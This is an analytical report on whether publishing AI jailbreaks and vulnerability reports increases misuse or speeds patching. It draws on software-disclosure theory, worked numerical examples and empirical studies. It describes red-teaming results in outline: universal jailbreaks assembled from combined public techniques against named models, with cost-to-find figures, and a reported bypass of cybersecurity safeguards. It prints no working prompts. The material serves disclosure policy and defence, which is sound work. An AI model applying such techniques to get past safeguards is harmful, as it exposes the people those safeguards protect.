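# Effects of publishing jailbreaks and AI vulnerability reports on misuse and patching

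## What is disclosed, to whom and how it gets fixed

AI companies build safeguards into their models so that a chatbot refuses to help with, for example, making a chemical weapon or writing ransomware. Someone who finds a way past these safeguards, or a security flaw in the product around the model, can publish the discovery, report it privately or keep it to themselves. Security researchers have argued about the same choice for ordinary software for decades. Most of the vocabulary for discussing AI disclosure comes from that argument and fits fairly well, but the methods for fixing software flaws carry over to AI much less well.

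### Jailbreaks and vulnerabilities

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that make an AI model produce what its safeguards should block. An AI vulnerability is a security flaw in an AI product, or in the software around a model, that lets an attacker do something unauthorised, such as steal data or run code. A vulnerability in an AI email assistant endangers the people who use it, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the victims may never have used the product.

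Companies often handle jailbreaks and vulnerabilities through separate channels, or handle only one of them. Google's bug bounty for AI products (a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws) excludes jailbreaks, which it treats as a content issue, though the company invites people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" to cover both, defining it as any condition that allows a breach of a system's safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed. "Flaw" has the same meaning here.

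Jailbreaks differ a great deal in reach. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Where "wide" begins is less settled than the word suggests:

- Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, call a jailbreak universal if it consistently works on a majority of the test questions in one domain.
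- Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, want a success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.
- CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes a universal jailbreak as one added text that works on many different requests, even in unrelated domains.

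A claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on what counts as universal. Cunningham and colleagues report that, after more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack on their final system drew answers to all eight test questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. That would be true even if an attack had succeeded on six of the eight, which would be enough to meet the same paper's majority definition of a universal jailbreak.

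A jailbreak with broad reach can still pose little danger if its capability gain is small. Capability gain is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the best alternative already available, so it shrinks as the alternatives improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. A jailbroken model that could find Log4Shell would have been valuable to attackers in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, but would give them nothing today because every scanner already detects it.

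The last distinction is between a prompt, which is one particular text, and a technique, which is a general method that can generate an enormous number of prompts. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and estimated that these have more than 100 million valid combinations. They wrote new versions because they expected developers to have already blocked the exact wordings that were widely shared. They tested 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Publicly known methods in new wording therefore still worked on two of the four models. The test left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so it doesn't show whether the other two models would resist those.

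Anyone who can paste text can use a published jailbreak prompt, but applying a published technique takes some skill.

### What a patch is

A patch is any change, such as new code, a retrained model or an updated safety classifier, that stops people from exploiting a known flaw. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as harmful. A patch's effect depends mostly on who runs the flawed system.

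With ordinary software, and with AI products that customers run on their own machines, the vendor writes the fix and then somebody has to install it. Until they do, the flaw stays open. This is why CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that knowledge of a flaw can favour attackers when the people running the software have no way to remedy it. (CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University which has taken in reports of software flaws and brokered fixes since 1988.)

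A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can change it for everyone at once, without customers having to install anything. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

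Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot patch the copies already taken. The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that external safeguards such as content filters are trivial to disable on these models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that users can modify the model itself outside the developer's control. Keeping a jailbreak for such a model secret therefore gives little protection, since an attacker with some technical skill can remove the safeguards by retraining the model instead.

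Open-weight models also limit the value of hosted jailbreaks, because an attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking a hosted model if a freely available one can already do the harmful task. Estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones range from several months in the Singapore document to about a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A jailbreak of a leading hosted model is most useful to an attacker during that period, before open models catch up.

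Central control lets a developer distribute a patch quickly, but the patch may still be poor. Blocking one prompt may leave the technique untouched, and trying to block the technique will catch some innocent requests that resemble it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in *Rapid Response*. They took six jailbreaking strategies, showed each of five defences a few successful examples, and used a language model to generate many similar attacks as training material. They then tested the defences on new attacks, some using the same strategy and others using a variant that the defence had not seen.

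The best defence, a retrained classifier, needed only one example of each strategy to cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 99.6% for the same strategies and 93.6% for the unseen variants. A filter that matched text patterns also did well on the familiar attacks, but its performance fell much more on the variants. Refusals of harmless requests rose under all five methods, though only slightly for the retrained classifier. The experiment used 2024 models, and the experimenters chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could try others. But if one example is enough to build a decent block, a developer who takes private reports seriously may not need anything that publication would add.

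Safety classifiers block some harmless requests, but developers can reduce the number. Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier flags harmless coding and debugging work more often than the old one did, and the company had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, as a safety margin. It later retrained the model's biology classifier to let more harmless questions through, according to *Improving Fable 5’s Biology Safeguards*. Better classifiers can also ease the trade-off between stopping jailbreaks and refusing harmless requests. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers against universal jailbreaks raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to the company's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and refused 0.38% of live traffic, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Their newer system flagged 0.05% in a trial on live traffic.

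### The finder's options

CERT/CC reduces vulnerability disclosure to two questions that everyone involved asks repeatedly: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? Answering the second means choosing how much detail to disclose, when and to whom, and the standard disclosure options are combinations of these three choices.

| Option | How much detail | When | To whom |
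|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Enough to use the flaw | At any time, whether or not a patch exists | Everyone |
| Coordinated disclosure | Everything to the developer; as much as the finder chooses to the public | Publication follows a patch or an agreed deadline | The developer first, then everyone |
| Limited disclosure | That the flaw exists and how serious it is, without the details needed to use it | Before or after a patch | Everyone |
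| No disclosure | None | Never | Nobody |

The rows overlap because coordination determines the order of events, and a finder who has coordinated can still publish everything or only an outline at the end. The embargo is the agreed period during which those told of a flaw do not publish it. The finder and vendor negotiate its length, sometimes through a third party, as CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains. A finder can also report to the developer and never publish, as some bounty programmes require through secrecy agreements.

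CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* sets out the rationale for each option in software. People who keep a flaw to themselves hope that attackers will not find it. Limited disclosure is meant to slow attackers while the vendor works on a fix, but still tell users enough to protect themselves. Supporters of full disclosure want customers to see the whole problem so they can defend themselves and demand action, and want other researchers to be able to check the claim.

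Helping customers protect themselves is a weak reason to publish the details of a jailbreak for a hosted model, because customers cannot install a patch or change a setting that stops a stranger from jailbreaking it. The remaining reasons are to put pressure on the developer and to allow independent checking. These may be good reasons, but a finder can often achieve these aims by publishing less than a working prompt.

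Deciding whom to tell about an AI flaw is more complicated than the table suggests because, as Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, similar systems often share the same flaw. Many researchers tell only one developer, so the other affected firms don't find out. Publishing the flaw informs all of those firms at once, but it also informs attackers.

Reporting a flaw privately is sometimes barely possible. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues attribute the habit of posting jailbreaks on social media partly to confusing channels. When a channel is missing or confusing, the finder's only realistic alternatives to publishing are to stay silent or send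 an email that may go unread.

### Two meanings of aggregation

"Aggregating jailbreaks" can mean two things, which have opposite effects. One is making a prompt collection, which is a website, repository or forum thread that gathers many working jailbreaks. This saves attackers from having to search for them, even if every one was already public.

Aggregate reporting means publishing totals, such as how many jailbreaks people found and how fast developers fixed them, without publishing the jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, want an independent body to publish the frequency and severity of each model's jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them, so that the public and policymakers can see how secure the models are. Such figures give attackers very little help. For example, Timm and colleagues reported that a universal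 jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Regulators can use those figures to see where safeguards are weak, and although attackers can use them to choose which model to try first, they would still have to find a jailbreak themselves.

### Compared with what?

Publication does not necessarily cause the misuse that follows it. The effect of a disclosure is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, but researchers can observe only what happened.

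Estimating what would have happened without publication involves several factors. One is rediscovery, when a second party finds the same flaw independently. If rediscovery is likely, keeping the flaw secret gains little time. Another is copycat use, when people use a published flaw they would not have found themselves. This is the part of later misuse that can fairly be attributed to publication. A third is how soon the developer would have learned of the flaw anyway.

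Any claim about the effect of publishing a jailbreak has to specify the alternative, because publication can lead to less misuse than silence but far more than a private report that works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small group uses an unpublished jailbreak ten times a week and the developer would take 30 weeks to notice. Silence would then lead to 300 misuses. If publication attracts copycats and raises misuse to 200 a week, but the developer patches within one week, the total is 200, which is 100 fewer than with silence. If the patch takes two weeks, the total is 400, which is 100 more. If the finder reports privately instead and the developer patches within one week, the total is ten.

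The example also assumes that attackers give up when the patch arrives. They may instead move to another technique, model or tool, which is called displacement. If the original group carries on elsewhere at ten misuses a week for the remaining 29 weeks, the total after publication is 490, and the benefit disappears. Timm and colleagues warn that malicious users could shop around among leading models, since the cost of breaking them varies more than a hundredfold.

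Three outcomes therefore need tracking: total misuse across all models and tools, displacement, and the speed and quality of patches. A good patch stops the technique, not only the published wording, and blocks few harmless requests. A related measure for software is time to exploit, which runs from the publication of a flaw or its patch to the flaw's first known use in an attack.

Total misuse matters most and is the hardest to measure. Developers hold the logs of what people ask hosted models, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that both the extent of misuse and the speed of the response remain opaque to policymakers and the public. The logs are also incomplete. Developers can count the attempts a classifier blocked, but a jailbreak that got past it looks like any other conversation unless later monitoring catches it. Open-weight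 models running on private machines send the developer no logs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Such reports show that misuse happens, but not how often, or whether it rose or fell after a particular publication. The evidence is even weaker for flaws that finders kept to themselves. CERT/CC observes that data on non-disclosure in software are hard to get because the flaws are hidden. Researchers mostly count things that are easier to measure, such as copies of a published prompt, success rates in tests or days until a patch.

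## What theory predicts about publishing a flaw

Because total misuse is hard to count, arguments about disclosure rely heavily on theoretical models. Lawyers, economists and security engineers built most of these for ordinary software in the 2000s, so they apply to AI only by analogy. They can't forecast how much harm a particular jailbreak will do, but they are useful because people who use them have to state their assumptions, and a few of those assumptions determine the conclusion.

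### Which side learns more

Publishing a flaw informs attackers and defenders at the same time. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to reconcile the computer-security maxim that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime warning that loose lips sink ships. He rated disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, which produces four cases.

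| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Supporters of open source assume that attackers learn almost nothing new from disclosure, and that disclosure improves the design of the defence and spreads it to others who need it. Swire argues that secrecy works better than they admit whenever one of those assumptions fails. Armies keep secrets because they can inform their own side without informing the enemy, and can order a defence into place. Disclosure does more good when there are many defenders, nobody commands them and no private channel reaches them all.

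On this account, a jailbreak of a hosted model is closer to the military case, because a finder can tell one company, and that company can change the model for everyone. Users of open-weight models are scattered, and no central authority directs them. This would normally favour disclosure, but the person running the copy may be the attacker and not want to install a defence.

Swire also explains that secrecy often fails in computing because attackers can easily keep trying. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* observes that a hidden pit may catch the first intruder, but later ones learn where the pits are. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights the variable L in Swire's model, which stands for how much an attacker learns from each attack. L is probably high for a chatbot, since an attacker can send many prompts and read every refusal until the developer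 closes the account. A developer therefore shouldn't count on hiding how its safeguards work. Whether someone who finds a working jailbreak should hide it is a separate question, but attackers being able to try repeatedly makes it more likely that somebody else will find one.

### Whether attackers would have found it anyway

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) modeled the rediscovery of software flaws mathematically and found little evidence that disclosing them does any good, even when the disclosure goes through the vendor.

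Imagine a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If she tells the vendor, the vendor announces the flaw and releases a patch on the same day. Attackers read the announcement and break into the machines of customers who have not yet installed the patch. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If she keeps quiet, perhaps nobody ever finds the flaw, and the cost is zero. But an attacker might find it and exploit it privately for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices and the public phase follows anyway. If p is the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, disclosure reduces the expected cost only when

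p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, for example, p has to exceed 80%. Rescorla expected private exploitation to be fairly limited, because few attackers would know about the flaw and heavy use would reveal it.

He then tried to estimate p from a public database of software flaws. If finders were using up a limited supply of flaws, discoveries in a given program should slow down as it ages, but he saw little sign of that. Under the interpretation most favourable to disclosure, half of the flaws were found within about two and a half years. He also could not rule out a supply so large that the chance of rediscovering any particular flaw was negligible. Even certain rediscovery would not by itself justify disclosure, because people generally prefer to suffer the same harm later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an attacker's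 eventual discovery would have to do at least 12% more harm than disclosure now for disclosure to be worthwhile.

Other researchers doubted that rediscovery was so rare. In a mailing-list exchange with Rescorla in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon said that, in his experience, the bugs he found were ones other people were likely to find. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for evidence in Microsoft's security bulletins. Of 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited a finder between 2002 and 2004, at least 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders before the patch came out. This is probably an undercount because it leaves out attackers, who don't send in reports, and anyone who found the flaw after the patch.

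Ozment concluded that rediscovery is too common to ignore. That seems right, but a rediscovery rate of 7.7% is not obviously enough to justify disclosure, because private exploitation would have to do twelve times as much harm as public exploitation. But Microsoft usually patched flaws in less than three months, so the rate covers a short period, and the chance of rediscovery would grow over several years. If 7.7% of flaws were rediscovered every three months, half would be rediscovered in a little over two years, which is close to Rescorla's most favourable estimate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the finder expects the flaw to survive.

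Rescorla's case against reporting a flaw to the vendor depends on the patch revealing the flaw while customers are slow to install it. He acknowledges in a footnote that fixing flaws privately, where possible, could change the result. The developer of a hosted AI model can fix flaws this way. Rescorla's argument therefore still applies to publishing a jailbreak, but it gives little reason not to report one privately.

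The other difference is in what counts as rediscovery. Two people are unlikely to write the same prompt, but an attacker only needs one that works as well. Ozment suggests that software researchers rediscover flaws partly because they use similar tools, and because many people look for examples of a new class of flaw. Jailbreak finders also share techniques, and FAR.AI broke two leading models by randomly combining public ones. For AI, then, p is better understood as the chance that attackers find something equally useful.

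When p in this sense is high, publishing one jailbreak does little to help attackers, and patching it does little to stop them. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models software updates as a game between vendors, users and a hacker, in which releasing an update discloses the flaw it fixes. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for a new, unknown flaw with little effort. By the same reasoning, the easier it is to find jailbreaks for a model, the easier it is to defend publishing one.

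### How a deadline changes the developer's behaviour

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, assume that disclosure policy can change how fast a vendor patches, whereas Rescorla's formula treats that speed as fixed. A body such as CERT/CC gives the vendor a protected period to produce a patch and publishes the flaw when it ends. The vendor would rather work slowly because patching faster costs more money, but the chance that an attacker finds the flaw grows every day.

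In a 2004 version of the model, as Ozment summarises it, neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy is best for society. Vendors take too long to release a patch without a deadline, and the best deadline is shorter than the vendor would choose. This remains true when some customers fail to install the patch. Ozment agrees with the conclusion but objects that the model doesn't include the tradeoff between the harm from early publication and the risk of rediscovery, which Rescorla had questioned.

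A deadline is useful mainly because it threatens publication. If the vendor believes the threat and finishes the patch in time, nobody has to publish an unpatched flaw. The threat may be needed more for jailbreaks than for software flaws, because the victims of a jailbreak are often not the developer's customers and can't switch to a competitor. But disclosure policy affects the quality of a patch as well as its speed, as Arora, Telang and Xu note. A developer in a hurry can block only the reported wording, or block far too much, and treat the problem as solved.

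No single deadline suits every flaw. Ozment describes a competing model by Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan in which the best deadline depends on how hard the flaw is to patch, how much risk it poses and who uses the software. They also found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no policy can guarantee that all of them will patch it. This is a serious problem for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because publishing as soon as the fastest company has patched its model exposes the others.

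### Why AI may differ from software

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back its larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics objected, using arguments from software security, that attackers could build their own model anyway and that defenders needed access to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) concluded in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these arguments often don't apply to AI research.

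They argue that disclosure works well for software because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it cheaply. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help anyone build better bunkers against nuclear attack.

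Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse is more like a flaw in a lock than a flaw in software, because it is hard to patch. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no patch can fix. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and running it on ordinary calls could mean surveillance, expense and false alarms. Defenders may also gain less from publication than its supporters suppose, because large technology companies employ many researchers who could have made the same discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their analysis leaves out the wider benefits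 of open science, which could still justify publication.

Their argument is about AI research and applies only partly to jailbreaks. A developer can patch a hosted model centrally, as with a website, which by their criteria favours disclosure. But the patch may block the prompt without blocking the technique behind it, so it isn't the complete fix that makes disclosure attractive for software. Once a jailbroken model has helped write a convincing scam, banks and the people who receive it have to defend against it.

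Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that publication makes the most difference to copycat use by people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The size of the zone depends on what the finder publishes, because far more unskilled people can use a working prompt than a description of a technique.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten people privately use a jailbreak that will stay unfixed for 240 days unless someone publishes it. That allows 2,400 user-days of misuse, counting each day that one user has access as one user-day. Publication immediately raises the number of users to 500, but it also alerts the developer.

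| What the finder does | Users | Days until the patch | User-days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stays silent | 10 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Publishes, and the developer is fast | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Publishes, and the developer is slow | 500 | 14 | 7,000 |
| Reports privately | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Reports privately, and the developer ignores it | 10 | 240 | 2,400 |

Publishing a jailbreak leads to less misuse than staying silent if the number of users after publication, multiplied by the days until the patch (T), is less than the number of private users multiplied by the days the jailbreak would otherwise have lasted. Here that means 500 × T < 2,400, so the patch has to arrive in under 4.8 days. For publication to lead to less misuse than the private report, the patch would have to arrive within about 14 hours.

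The private report is much better because it alerts the developer without giving the jailbreak 490 new users. It still beats publication with a three-day patch as long as the developer fixes the jailbreak within 150 days.

Private reporting can be the worse choice if the developer ignores the report. Suppose the finder expects a patch within three days of publication but isn't sure that anyone reads the company's security inbox. Reporting privately and never publishing is still better unless the chance that the company ignores the report exceeds about 57%. Setting a 30-day deadline for publication makes private reporting better still. If the company does nothing, ten people use the jailbreak for 30 days and 500 use it for the three days after publication, a total of 1,800 user-days. Immediate publication is then better only if the chance that the company ignores the report is above 80%.

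But carrying out the threat can backfire. If the developer needs 14 days after publication, the total rises to 7,300, about three times what it would be if the researcher stayed silent. Setting a deadline for a slow developer is worthwhile only if the threat itself is likely to produce a patch.

### Changing the assumptions

Counting user-days treats all users alike, which understates the harm done by the private group. Rescorla expected people who exploit a flaw in secret to choose more valuable targets. If each of the original ten does ten times as much harm per day as a newcomer, silence leads to the equivalent of 24,000 user-days of misuse, and publication does less harm than silence if the patch arrives within about 40 days. Publication with a three-day patch (1,770) even does less harm than a private report with a 30-day patch (3,000). So full disclosure can do less harm than coordinated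 disclosure, but only if a dangerous group is already exploiting the flaw and the developer responds much faster to publication than to a private report.

User-days are also a poor measure of harm that takes only one session. Someone who obtains usable instructions for a weapon on the first day still has them after the patch. For that kind of misuse, the number of people who ever get access matters more than how long they have it, and publication is dangerous however quickly the developer patches the flaw.

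If an equally good alternative exists, the capability gain is close to zero, and so are the differences between the rows of the table. This applies only to people who have access to the alternative. A copycat may know only the published prompt, even though a skilled attacker may know several other methods.

For an open-weight model, no patch would end the misuse, so publication would allow 120,000 user-days of misuse over the same 240 days, compared with 2,400 if the finder stayed silent. This difference is not decisive, because the extra harm comes from people who lack the skills to retrain the safeguards away, and more capable attackers gain almost nothing from the jailbreak. A private report to the developer helps only with future versions.

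A patch that blocks the prompt but not the technique especially weakens the case for publication. By the time a patch arrives after three days, the published jailbreak has already caused 1,500 user-days of misuse, only 900 fewer than silence would cause in total. If just four of the 500 users have learned enough to reword the prompt, their misuse over the remaining 237 days will exceed that difference. A private report followed by the same patch might achieve nothing, since the original ten users could also reword the prompt, but it would be no worse than silence.

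Silence does more harm when other people are likely to rediscover the jailbreak. If rediscovery means that 50 people use it on average over the period, silence leads to 12,000 user-days of misuse, and publication leads to less if the patch arrives in under 24 days. Rediscovery also makes delay after a private report more harmful. With 50 users, a 30-day fix allows 1,500 user-days of misuse, the same as publication with a three-day patch. This is a reason to set a short deadline rather than to publish at once.

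### The arguments for each choice

Full disclosure makes the most sense when a developer could fix a flaw but won't. Publication then makes inaction embarrassing, and customers and regulators learn that the safeguard doesn't work. In 2004, Rescorla found no good data showing that embarrassment leads to more secure software. Ozment cites early measurements in which immediate publication did make vendors patch sooner, though attacks also increased.

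Supporters of full disclosure also argue that defenders learn from it. Ariel Waissbein, replying to Rescorla on the same mailing list, said the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and builds a theory around them. Rescorla's paper is compatible with this argument. He criticised the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw, but thought research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. For jailbreaks, this favours publishing a new technique over publishing another prompt that uses an old one.

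The remaining argument for full disclosure is that attackers already know about the flaw. If they do, publication does little harm and warns everyone else, and Rescorla accepts that evidence of active exploitation changes his calculation. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied when governments should publish information that terrorists might use. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise it, their answer depends on how likely the attackers are to have the knowledge already and on whether openness leads to repairs. The effect of publishing a jailbreak therefore depends on two uncertain quantities, the share of potential attackers who already know it and the number of days that publicity takes off the repair time. Knowing that a few attackers have the jailbreak is not enough to justify publication, as the ten users in the example show.

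The argument for withholding a flaw depends on how many people would copy the attack and how long the flaw would stay usable after publication. For ordinary software, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure speeds up the spread of attacks. If a patch is slow or impossible, the additional attackers can keep using the flaw. Finders sometimes defend publishing by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every researcher could use it, and they suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make.

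This is a good reason to withhold a jailbreak from the public, but a weak reason to withhold it from the developer of a hosted model. Staying silent would be better than reporting the jailbreak privately only if the report leaked, or if attackers gained more from studying the patch than they lost because of it, which is unlikely when the developer can fix the model quietly.

Coordinated disclosure is the best default for hosted models, since it gets most of the benefit of publication without attracting copycats before the patch. Its success depends on how quickly, if at all, the developer acts on a private report, and on whether the embargo holds. If the jailbreak in the example leaked on day 10 and the patch still arrived on day 30, the total would be 10,100 user-days, worse than any row in the table. Telling several developers protects more models but makes a leak more likely.

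## Attacks and patches after software flaws are published

The effect of publishing a flaw depends mainly on how many new attackers it attracts and how soon a patch follows. Researchers can measure both more easily for ordinary software than for jailbreaks, because public databases list software flaws with their publication dates and security products log attempts to exploit them. However, researchers only observed flaws that other people had chosen to publish or withhold, and did not assign them at random. Their findings also apply to AI only by analogy.

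### Attacks before and after publication

A honeypot is a computer connected to the internet as bait. It has no legitimate users, so nearly all the traffic it receives is hostile. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used records from 14 honeypots, covering nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one by matching the traffic to known attack patterns.

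A flaw could be secret (neither published nor patched), published without a patch, or patched. Arora and colleagues used three methods to estimate how attacks change when a flaw moves from one of these states to another. Their estimates are changes in attacks per computer per day.

| Method | Publishing without a patch | Patching a public flaw | Patching a secret flaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changes between periods, compared with flaws in another state | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
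| Each flaw compared with itself in another state | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| The same, allowing for time since publication and patch | Sharp rise | About −31 | Sharp rise |

All three methods suggest that attacks increase after someone publishes a flaw, and after a vendor reveals a secret flaw by patching it. Their results differ on whether patching a flaw that is already public reduces attacks. The third method gives a large reduction of 31 attacks a day, and Arora and colleagues rely on it to argue that patching is very beneficial. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with the raw data, in which unpatched public flaws received an average of 0.45 attacks a day.

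The first row of the paper's table also seems to contain an error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the row lists this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting only that entry would reduce the estimated effect of publishing from 0.74 to about 0.25, and the estimated effect of patching a public flaw to roughly zero.

The study also drew on few events. The honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws. Over the year, the number of published but unpatched flaws went from 80 to 79, while the number of secret flaws fell from 38 to 5 and the number of patched flaws rose from 210 to 244. Most flaws that stopped being secret therefore seem to have been patched at about the same time, which leaves very few cases of publication without a patch. The data make it likely that publication increased attacks, but I would not trust any of the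 study's estimates of how much.

The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was made public with a patch, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learn from patches how to exploit a flaw. That is plausible, but the difference may also arise because vendors hurry to patch the flaws that attackers would want most. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and they record attempted attacks rather than damage.

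*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used the antivirus company Symantec's records of programs downloaded by 11 million Windows computers since 2008. For each malicious file known to exploit a published flaw, Bilge and Dumitras searched the records for the file's first appearance. If it appeared before the flaw was published, attackers must have already known about the flaw. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited before publication. After publication, the number of attacks on these flaws grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

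The upper end of that range is probably too large to be an illusion, but the study compares download counts from before publication with antivirus detections from afterwards. Publication also tends to bring a patch, new antivirus signatures and press attention within days, so the study can't separate their effects.

Some of the increase may come from the original attackers rather than copycats, because attackers who expect a flaw to stop being useful have a reason to use it more while they can. In 2011, the people who broke into the security company RSA sent their exploit to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. The results also provide little evidence about flaws known only to their finders, because attackers had already found all 18 flaws.

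*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, compares full disclosure with a realistic alternative, which neither of the previous studies does. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems watch a company's network for known attack patterns. Some of the flaws had become public through full disclosure. For the others, the finder had told the software or security vendors first. The paper calls this limited disclosure, but it is closer to coordinated disclosure as defined in this report.

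Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. On LSE's business blog, Ransbotham and Mitra argue that attackers gave up earlier because defenders had deployed countermeasures sooner. They decline to conclude that coordinated disclosure is better.

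Their caution is reasonable, but the same total number of attacks can do different amounts of harm. An attack in the first week reaches more unprotected computers than one in the tenth, and alerts don't show which attacks succeeded. But if attackers abandon a flaw early, fewer of the people who are slow to protect themselves may become victims. Ransbotham and Mitra also expect attackers who abandon one flaw to move to another, so a shorter campaign against one flaw may not reduce crime overall.

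### Paying finders to report privately

Someone who finds a flaw can also sell it to a company that passes it to the vendor and protects its own subscribers in the meantime. Two such markets, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, were operating when *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) tested whether they reduce attacks. Critics feared that attackers might work out the flaw from the protection subscribers received.

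Ransbotham and colleagues matched alerts from 2006 and 2007 to 1,252 flaws, of which attackers exploited 153. After adjusting for recorded differences between flaws, they found:

- no significant difference in whether attackers ever exploited a flaw;
- a risk of exploitation about 55% lower in the first month and 73% lower in the first week for flaws that came through a market, though the evidence for both is weak because attackers exploited only 74 flaws within a month and 39 within a week;
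- about 27% fewer alerts for market flaws, a result with much stronger statistical support.

So there was no sign that leaks outweighed the benefits, and private sale may have given defenders some time. But the study can't show how much of that came from secrecy. Its comparison group includes both flaws that CERT/CC coordinated and flaws that finders posted to public mailing lists. A market also pays for discoveries, checks them and protects subscribers, any of which could affect the result.

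### Does public exploit code make attacks more likely?

Exploit code, a program or set of instructions that uses a flaw, is the closest software equivalent to a working jailbreak prompt. It would therefore help to know whether releasing it does more harm than describing the flaw, but these studies address only closely related questions.

Arora and colleagues found no significant effect of exploit code availability on attacks. This was a weak test, because their model already included a separate baseline for almost every attacked flaw, leaving very little variation in attacks for exploit availability to explain.

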